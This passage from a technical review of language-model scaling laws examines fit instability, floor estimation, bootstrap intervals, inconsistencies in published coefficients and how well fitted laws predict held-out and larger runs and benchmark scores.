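They also used four sets of real runs: the reconstructed 2022 data, the Llama 3 runs, 149 runs from Apple researchers and 81 from Marin. For each set, they fitted the additive form from 3,125 starts, then looked for other fits with an equal or lower error. At 300 times the largest training compute, these fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

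Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so many other fits could match or beat them. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber losses and kept the optimiser's default stopping rule, so some of their fits may have stopped early for the same reason as the 2022 fit. Summing the losses and tightening the stopping rule would probably narrow the spread, but the artificial example shows that some would remain.

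To find the lowest possible error, they used a method called branch and bound. They first rewrote the additive form as

L = E + c_N·r_N^s + c_D·r_D^t,

where s = ln(N/N_min) and t = ln(D/D_min), c_N and c_D are the values of the two terms at the smallest model and shortest run, and r_N = e^(−α) and r_D = e^(−β). Raising any of the five coefficients now raises or leaves unchanged every prediction on the fitted runs. For any box of coefficient values, the lowest and highest corners therefore bracket every prediction inside it. If a measured loss lies outside the bracket, no fit in the box can avoid that error. The program discards boxes whose unavoidable error exceeds the best fit so far, splits the others and repeats until it has proved how close the best fit is to the minimum.

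The same search can find the highest and lowest forecasts among all near-best fits. This took about two minutes on 60 processor cores for the three-coefficient example. The search was too slow for the five-coefficient law at the required precision, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from a local search, and the true ranges are at least as wide. Even without the proof, c_N and c_D are better coefficients to fit and publish than a_N and a_D, because they describe losses near the data.

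### Estimating the irreducible loss

The floor is the hardest coefficient to estimate and has the most influence on a long extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues got widely different floors from the independent samples of 128 runs per scale described earlier. A predicted ranking of two architectures far beyond the sweep can therefore depend mainly on their floor estimates, which are noisy.

In Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two transformer designs, which one was predicted to do better at large sizes depended on whether the fit gave them a shared floor or separate ones. The designs place the layers that rescale the model's internal values either before each block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm scaled better over the range tested, from 4 to 134 million parameters. With separate floors, the fitted curves crossed beyond that range, and post-norm did better at larger sizes. With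 a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both fits predicted a held-out size about equally well, so the data did not show which was right. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm partly because it was also easier to tune.

Two architectures can reasonably share a loss floor E when they train on the same text with the same tokenizer, because E should then reflect the text. However, this assumption determines how the architectures compare when the fits are extrapolated far, so a paper that uses it should report fits with and without it.

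Another option is to regularise E by adding a penalty that pulls it towards a plausible value. This prevents absurd results, such as the floor of zero in Schaipp's three-term fit. It also makes forecasts more stable, but the extra stability comes from the chosen value, and an interval calculated afterwards will not include uncertainty about that value.

Fitting differences between runs, so that E cancels out, helped on the full Farseer grid. But when Videau and colleagues used only the edges of that grid, fitting differences raised the coupled form's error on the furthest runs from 1.6% to 5.9%. Differences discard the information in the overall level of the loss, which a sparse sweep may need.

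Setting the exponents equal (α = β) removes one coefficient from the fit. In the *(Mis)Fitting* experiments, this brought fits to final losses much closer to the law published in 2022. Lourie and colleagues found that it slightly improved predictions for their 268-million-parameter models but worsened them for models with 67 to 134 million parameters. A fit with equal exponents may predict the loss well, but it assumes that the best number of tokens per parameter is constant, so it can't show whether that number changes.

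### Bootstrap intervals and their traps

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the law to many random resamples of the runs. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 resamples, and Ajroldi and colleagues used 1,000.

The optimiser has to reach the minimum on every refit, as the 2022 intervals showed. Ajroldi and colleagues reran it from the whole grid of starting points for every resample. Besiroglu and colleagues used a related optimiser, BFGS, which got very close to the minimum without a grid.

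The resampled units should also be independent. Losses at several token budgets that branch from one long run share its initialization and data order, so their errors are correlated. Resampling them individually makes the interval too narrow, and resampling whole runs is safer. In a hyperparameter search, resampling the runs at one scale and taking the lowest loss again returns the original best run in about 63% of resamples, so it gives little information about how much better a larger search would have done.

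A bootstrap doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Ajroldi and colleagues report a floor of 1.42 ± 0.25 for the additive form and 1.03 ± 0.09 for the coupled form. The second interval is narrow only because it is calculated assuming the coupled form is correct.

### Check the printed coefficients

A reader who puts the published OpenEuroLLM coefficients back into their formulas gets a surprise. For 1.71 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, the additive form gives

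1.418 + 208.5·N^(−0.2807) + 528.7·D^(−0.2534) ≈ 1.418 + 0.534 + 0.824 ≈ 2.78,

while the coupled form gives

1.03 + (23,430·N^(−0.491) + 4,630·D^(−0.3496))^0.4105 ≈ 1.03 + (0.685 + 0.620)^0.4105 ≈ 2.15.

The predictions differ by 0.63 nats, but the root-mean-square errors on the held-out model of this size were only 0.0174 and 0.0056. Even if the larger error came entirely from one of the model's nine token budgets, that prediction would be off by only about 0.05 nats. At least one printed set of coefficients therefore cannot be the one used in the reported test.

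Averaging may be the cause. Ajroldi and colleagues report the mean of each coefficient over their bootstrap refits, and averaging the coefficients of several good fits can give a poor fit. For example, a refit with β = 0.2 and a_D = 69 and another with β = 0.3 and a_D = 810 both give a data term of 0.50 nats at 50 billion tokens, but their averages, β = 0.25 and a_D = 440, give 0.93. Averaging overestimates the data term because a few refits with a very large a_D dominate its mean. In the OpenEuroLLM additive fit, the standard error of a_D is about 2.5 times its mean, so the effect could be large there.

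This explanation is unconfirmed, and a misprint could also produce the mismatch. The published formula for the best loss at a given compute, which is also a bootstrap mean, gives 2.06 at this run's compute, while the tabulated coupled coefficients imply 2.13. That gap is also consistent with averaging. Ajroldi and colleagues released their runs and code, so a refit could settle the question.

The safest practice is to report the coefficients of one fit to all the data and to calculate intervals from the predictions of the refits. Exponents need at least four decimal places because, at 100 billion tokens, changing β by 0.001 changes the data term by 2.5%. Publishing one worked prediction beside the coefficients would let readers catch errors like these.

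### How many models and sizes

With the data held fixed, the additive form has three unknowns (E, a_N and α), so fitting it takes at least three model sizes, and a fourth to estimate the noise. The same reasoning applies to token budgets. The pre-norm comparison used three sizes, which helps explain why its floors were so uncertain.

Li and colleagues recommend covering several orders of magnitude in model size or data, and their experiments show why this range matters more than the number of runs. Dropping models above about 100 million parameters substantially changed the estimated best split of compute between model size and data. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 operations. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A sweep meant to find the best ratio therefore has to include ratios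 well below and well above it.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. Forecasts were generally most accurate when the fitted models were close in size to the target. But results vary between seeds, so several small models sometimes gave a better forecast than one large model. Including losses from partway through training, as well as the final ones, substantially improved accuracy.

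Li and colleagues found that intermediate losses only sometimes made fits more stable. The learning rate schedule may partly explain why, since a checkpoint from before the decay cannot replace a finished run. If the schedule allows it, intermediate losses add token budgets with little extra compute, but they do not add model sizes, and the spread of model sizes determines the floor.

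## Testing predictions on runs outside the sweep

Fitting adjusts the coefficients to the runs in the sweep, so a small error on those runs is weak evidence that the formula will accurately predict a planned run that differs from all of them. A planned run can differ in four ways. It can have more parameters than any model in the sweep, or train on more tokens per parameter. It can use a learning rate or batch size other than the best one, for instance because the hardware determines the batch size. Or it can follow another recipe, with a different warmup, schedule, optimizer or training text. A formula can predict one of these kinds of run well and another badly, and some published tests change two or more things at once.

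### Random held-out runs are an easier test

Predicting randomly removed runs is mostly interpolation, because their neighbours in the grid remain in the fit, and interpolating is easier than extrapolating. In an example with four scales equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, suppose the floor is known and the logarithm of each excess loss has the same noise σ. A straight line fitted to scales 1, 3 and 4 predicts scale 2 with a standard error of 0.65σ. A line fitted to scales 1, 2 and 3 predicts scale 4 with a standard error of 1.53σ, which is 2.3 times as large. If the true curve bends at a constant rate, the error from the bend is also 2.3 times as large at scale 4.

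The standard error keeps growing with distance from the data. With all four scales in the fit, it is 1.2σ one step beyond the data and 2.1σ three steps beyond. Zhao and Ren (2026) show the same widening with synthetic runs in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. They note that their uncertainty band assumes the floor and the power law are correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Videau and colleagues measured the difference on their two grids by scoring the same fits on four kinds of held-out run. The table gives the MAPE on each kind.

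| Grid and formula | Random runs | Larger models | More tokens | Far beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, additive | 0.77% | 1.48% | 1.98% | 2.46% |
| Farseer grid, coupled | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.88% | 2.31% |
| Their own grid, additive | 0.81% | 0.83% | 1.44% | 5.17% |
| Their own grid, coupled | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.58% | 0.70% |

The error rises from left to right in every row. On their own grid, the additive form's error is six times as large far outside the data as on random runs. Someone who tested only on random runs would expect errors below 1% from either formula.

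Other studies also use separate tests. Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most compute and, separately, those with the most data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) leaves out one combination of settings at a time to measure how well its formula fits. It also fits only the runs below a compute threshold and predicts the ones above it, to measure how far its recommendations can be trusted.

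### Larger models at a similar number of tokens per parameter

Wang and colleagues froze the ArchSpace coefficients and then trained four models with two to ten times the largest compute in the sweep. Two of them were also about 1.5 and 1.8 times the size of the largest swept model. All four had 9 to 13 training tokens per parameter, which is within the range of the sweep and close to the best split of compute between model size and training tokens.

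| Model | Compute (operations) | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error | Error as compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 1.79 billion | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.629 | 2.634 | +0.18% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5, 2.64 billion | 4.4 × 10^20 | 2.542 | 2.550 | +0.31% | 8% |
| OLMo3, 1.91 billion | 3.0 × 10^20 | 2.613 | 2.605 | −0.30% | 7% |
| OLMo3, 3.36 billion | 9.8 × 10^20 | 2.489 | 2.477 | −0.49% | 12% |

The average error is 0.32%, about the same as on the swept runs. The last column gives the change in compute that would shift the loss by as much as the error, based on the slope of the fitted best-loss curve. For Qwen3.5 models of the best size, raising compute from 10^20 to 10^21 operations lowers the predicted loss by 0.244 nats, so a 0.01-nat change in loss corresponds to a change of roughly 10% in compute.

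These runs test little besides the best-settings loss L*. Wang and colleagues trained each model once, with a learning rate and batch size close to the predicted optimum, so the excess-loss term ΔL added at most 0.0018 nats. L* alone predicts the four losses almost as well as L* and ΔL together, with an average error of 0.33%.

These forecasts are good for a developer planning one model, but less good for comparing architectures, which is what ArchSpace is for. At 10^21 operations, the two formulas predict almost the same best loss, 2.471 for Qwen3.5 and 2.473 for OLMo3. But the Qwen3.5 forecasts were too high and the OLMo3 forecasts too low, and both errors grew with compute. Correcting for the errors of the two largest runs would put Qwen3.5 ahead by about 0.02 nats, equivalent to roughly a fifth of the compute. The correction is approximate because it rests on one run per point, but the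 corrected gap is about ten times the predicted one.

Longer extrapolations in compute have also worked. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a law to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, using the best learning rate and seed for each. It then reports predictions for five models trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. The loss does not measure text prediction, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the ArchSpace ones.

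Predictions are worse when the test runs differ from the fitted runs in several ways at once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law for repeated text to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. It then used the law to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million parameters, at up to about 160 tokens per parameter and up to 64 passes over the same text. The root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.079, against 0.048 on the fitted runs. The paper calls this clean transfer, but the error is about 8%, or 0.2 nats at a loss of 2.5, which is more than twice the gain from doubling the parameters in the one-billion-parameter example at the start.

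### Longer training per parameter

The second ArchSpace test is the long run of the 1.2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model described earlier, which Wang and colleagues repeated with 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The model trained on about 130 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 in the longest swept run at that size. The smallest Qwen3.5 model in the sweep trained on almost 480, so the ratio was within the sweep's overall range. The test also used a much longer warmup than the sweep.

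The frozen formula predicted too high a loss for all 11 runs, including the six with a batch of 4 million tokens. The average error was 1.02%.

| Learning rate | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 2.5120 | 2.5138 | +0.07% |
| 0.001 | 2.5055 | 2.5140 | +0.34% |
| 0.002 | 2.4933 | 2.5190 | +1.03% |
| 0.003 | 2.4878 | 2.5256 | +1.52% |
| 0.004 | 2.4941 | 2.5328 | +1.55% |
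| 0.005 | 2.4969 | 2.5400 | +1.73% |

As the learning rate increases, the measured loss falls until 0.003, about 3.6 times the predicted optimum, and then rises, while the predicted loss rises throughout. The smallest prediction error, 0.07%, is for the recipe that the formula ranked best but that had the highest measured loss.

Both parts of the formula were wrong. L*, which is supposed to be the lowest achievable loss, comes to about 2.513 nats at this model size and training length, but all 11 runs reached a lower loss. ΔL added a penalty for high learning rates, although higher learning rates gave lower loss.

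The prediction for OLMo3 had a smaller error in the same test, 0.56%. However, Wang and colleagues reused the recipe they had tuned for Qwen3.5. A search for a better recipe could only have lowered the measured loss, and the prediction was already too high, so better tuning would have made the error larger.

The more accurate way of fitting also differs between the tests on larger models and those on longer training. In the version of the formula with a quadratic ΔL, fitting L* and ΔL together instead of in two stages cut the error on the larger OLMo3 models from 0.39% to 0.07%, and on the larger Qwen3.5 models from 0.27% to 0.23%. But it raised the error on the long Qwen3.5 runs from 0.96% to 1.17%.

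### Why 1% is a large error here

The 11 final losses ranged from 2.488 to 2.512, so the formula's average error of 1% is as large as the difference between the best and worst recipes. Predicting 2.5 for every run would have given an average error of 0.25%, although nobody could have known in advance to choose 2.5.

The formula also ranked the recipes poorly. The four recipes with the lowest predicted losses had the four highest measured losses. Across all 11 runs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured loss is about −0.7, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

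R² makes the failure obvious. It is zero for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average loss, and about −16 for this formula on these 11 runs. Much of that comes from constant overprediction, but subtracting the average error would still leave R² at about −3, because the formula ranks the runs in the wrong order. However, R² becomes unstable when the test runs have similar losses, so Videau and colleagues report it only for random held-out runs. A percentage error given with the spread of the measured losses is more informative than either the percentage error or R² alone.

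A percentage error in the loss looks small partly because it is a fraction of the whole loss, and most of the loss is the floor. The fitted floor for Qwen3.5 is about 1.72 nats, so at a loss of 2.5, a larger model or more data can remove only 0.78 nats. An error of 1% of the loss is 3.2% of that part. At a loss of 2.0 it would be 7%, so the same percentage is a worse error for better models. At a loss of 2.5, an error of 1% is equivalent to more than a quarter of the compute budget.

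Testing predicted differences in loss is one way to avoid the problem, because the floor cancels out. Wang and colleagues did this for the largest swept model of each architecture. Between each model's best run at 10^20 operations and the larger test run, the loss fell by 0.094 nats for Qwen3.5 and 0.146 nats for OLMo3. The formula predicted both falls to within 6%, which is stronger support for L* than the average error of 0.32%.

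When the loss is measured also matters, because the decay reversed the ranking of the learning rates. Before the decay, the recipe that the formula ranked first had the lowest loss of the 11, and the eventual winner was eighth. Testing the formula on those checkpoints would have made its recommendation look right.

### Other settings at larger scales

Lourie and colleagues ran a more direct test of formulas that include the settings. They fitted several to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and scored them on models of 67, 134 and 268 million, the last eight times the size of the largest fitted model. The formulas covered seven settings and differed in whether the best settings and the curvature change with scale.

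They scored the formulas only on good runs, those in the bowl-shaped region near the optimum. For the 268-million-parameter model, these were the best 20% to 50% of 64 random configurations, depending on the token budget. The table gives the mean squared error in bits per character, and its last column gives the square root of that error at the largest size.

| Formula | 67 million | 134 million | 268 million | Typical error at 268 million |
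|---|---|---|---|---|
| additive law, tuned runs only | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |
| best settings move with scale | 0.0028 | 0.0044 | 0.0066 | 0.08 |
| unrestricted quadratic | 0.0045 | 0.0052 | 0.0088 | 0.09 |
| same settings and curvature at every scale | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| both change with scale | 0.0037 | 0.0068 | 0.0101 | 0.10 |
| only curvature changes with scale | 0.0054 | 0.0072 | 0.0108 | 0.10 |
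| small neural network | 0.0089 | 0.0120 | 0.0155 | 0.12 |
| N and D only, no settings | 0.0115 | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 0.14 |

Formulas that use the settings predict better than one that uses only N and D. At 268 million parameters, the best formula cuts the squared error to a third, and even the version that ignores scale halves it. But a typical error is still 0.08 bits per character, or about 0.25 nats per token if a token has four or five characters. That is far too large for choosing between two reasonable learning rates.

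Lourie and colleagues conclude that none of the formulas fully captures the surface, because one that did would have an error close to that of the additive law on tuned runs. The additive law's squared error is more than 300 times smaller than the best formula's. This comparison is demanding, since the additive law has to predict only the lowest loss at each budget, while the other formulas have to predict every good run. Still, random seeds cannot explain much of the gap, because the seed noise in the small OpenEuroLLM models is 0.0027 nats, about a hundredth of the typical error.

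The ranking of the formulas is weak evidence because it depends on the regression's starting point. The neural network came last among the formulas with settings but could come first in similar set-ups. For all seven formulas that predicted individual runs, errors grew with each doubling of model size, so they would probably be larger still at a billion parameters.

### Comparing the two studies

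ArchSpace and the study by Lourie and colleagues both accurately predicted the loss of well-tuned models at larger scales, although ArchSpace reports errors of about 0.3% and Lourie and colleagues report that no model works. The typical error was about 0.009 nats for the four ArchSpace forecasts and roughly 0.014 nats per token for the additive law in the Lourie study. The Lourie study extrapolated further, about 64-fold in compute, compared with tenfold at most for ArchSpace.

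The difference is in the settings, where ArchSpace's 0.25% error was measured on the same runs used for the fit. The 11 long runs were the only ones outside the sweep on which ArchSpace tested ΔL away from its predicted optimum, and the formula ranked them in nearly the reverse order. Ajroldi and colleagues tested predicted optima on a held-out model and found the moderate errors given earlier, but they did not fit a formula for the loss at other settings across scales.

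The tasks also differed in difficulty. Wang and colleagues varied only the learning rate, by a factor of four to seven at each model depth, and the batch size, by a factor of 16 at most. Settings within such a narrow grid change the loss only a little, and a simple bowl-shaped function can describe that change well. Lourie and colleagues drew learning rates from a range spanning a factor of 10,000 and batch sizes from a range spanning a factor of 64, and they varied five other settings. Their settings changed the loss far more, even among good runs.

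Model size probably matters too. Lourie and colleagues fit models small enough that several directions of the settings still affect the loss, then extrapolate to a 268-million-parameter model for which only about one does. That model's size is within the ArchSpace sweep's fitted range of 85 million to 1.9 billion parameters. A bowl that keeps its proportions may describe the loss fairly well in that range but poorly below 34 million parameters.

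A fairer test, using runs already in the ArchSpace sweep, would be to fit the formula without the largest model size and score it on all the settings tried at that size. This would measure how well ΔL extrapolates over a narrow grid. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test, so the explanations given here are plausible but unchecked.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers usually want a capable model, and low loss is a proxy for capability. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when they have the same loss, regardless of size, settings or architecture. They checked this on multiple-choice tests such as AI2 ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions. For each task, models of different sizes and with two different placements of the normalization layers fell on a common curve relating performance to loss.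 *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports the same for models trained on repeated or paraphrased text, using benchmarks such as GSM8K and TriviaQA recast as text to predict.

If this holds, a better scaling law lets a developer reach any given level of ability with less compute. A loss forecast still does not give a score, because the curve from loss to score is different for every task and does not always rise steadily. In earlier work, Lourie and two co-authors found that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scale reliably. The correspondence between loss and ability also fails when the training text changes, so it cannot help compare two datasets.

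Wang and colleagues stress that loss and benchmark scores favoured different recipes in the ArchSpace runs, where losses were close together. They scored the 11 long runs on a suite that averages mathematics, two groups of multiple-choice questions and generative question answering. The run with the lowest loss used a learning rate of 0.003 and scored 27.9, while the highest score, 28.0, came with a learning rate of 0.004. On a separate set of benchmarks, the lowest-loss recipe was compared with two close alternatives and was not the best on any of the seven measures.

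This disagreement may be mostly noise. The rank correlation between low loss and a high suite score is about 0.85 across the 11 runs, but about 0.5 among the seven runs with the lowest losses. Many of the multiple-choice scores are close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. On the generative questions, where the models score above 50%, the recipe with the lowest loss also has the highest score. Loss therefore separated the poor recipes from the good ones but did not reliably order the good ones.

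Later training can change the score more than the choice among the 11 recipes, which differ by 1.1 points on the suite. After Wang and colleagues trained the selected model on another 10 billion tokens with a longer context, its score rose from 27.9 to 46.3, and changing only the learning rate in that stage moved it by almost two points. They had fitted the scaling law only to the first stage of training, so they did not use it here and searched for the settings directly.
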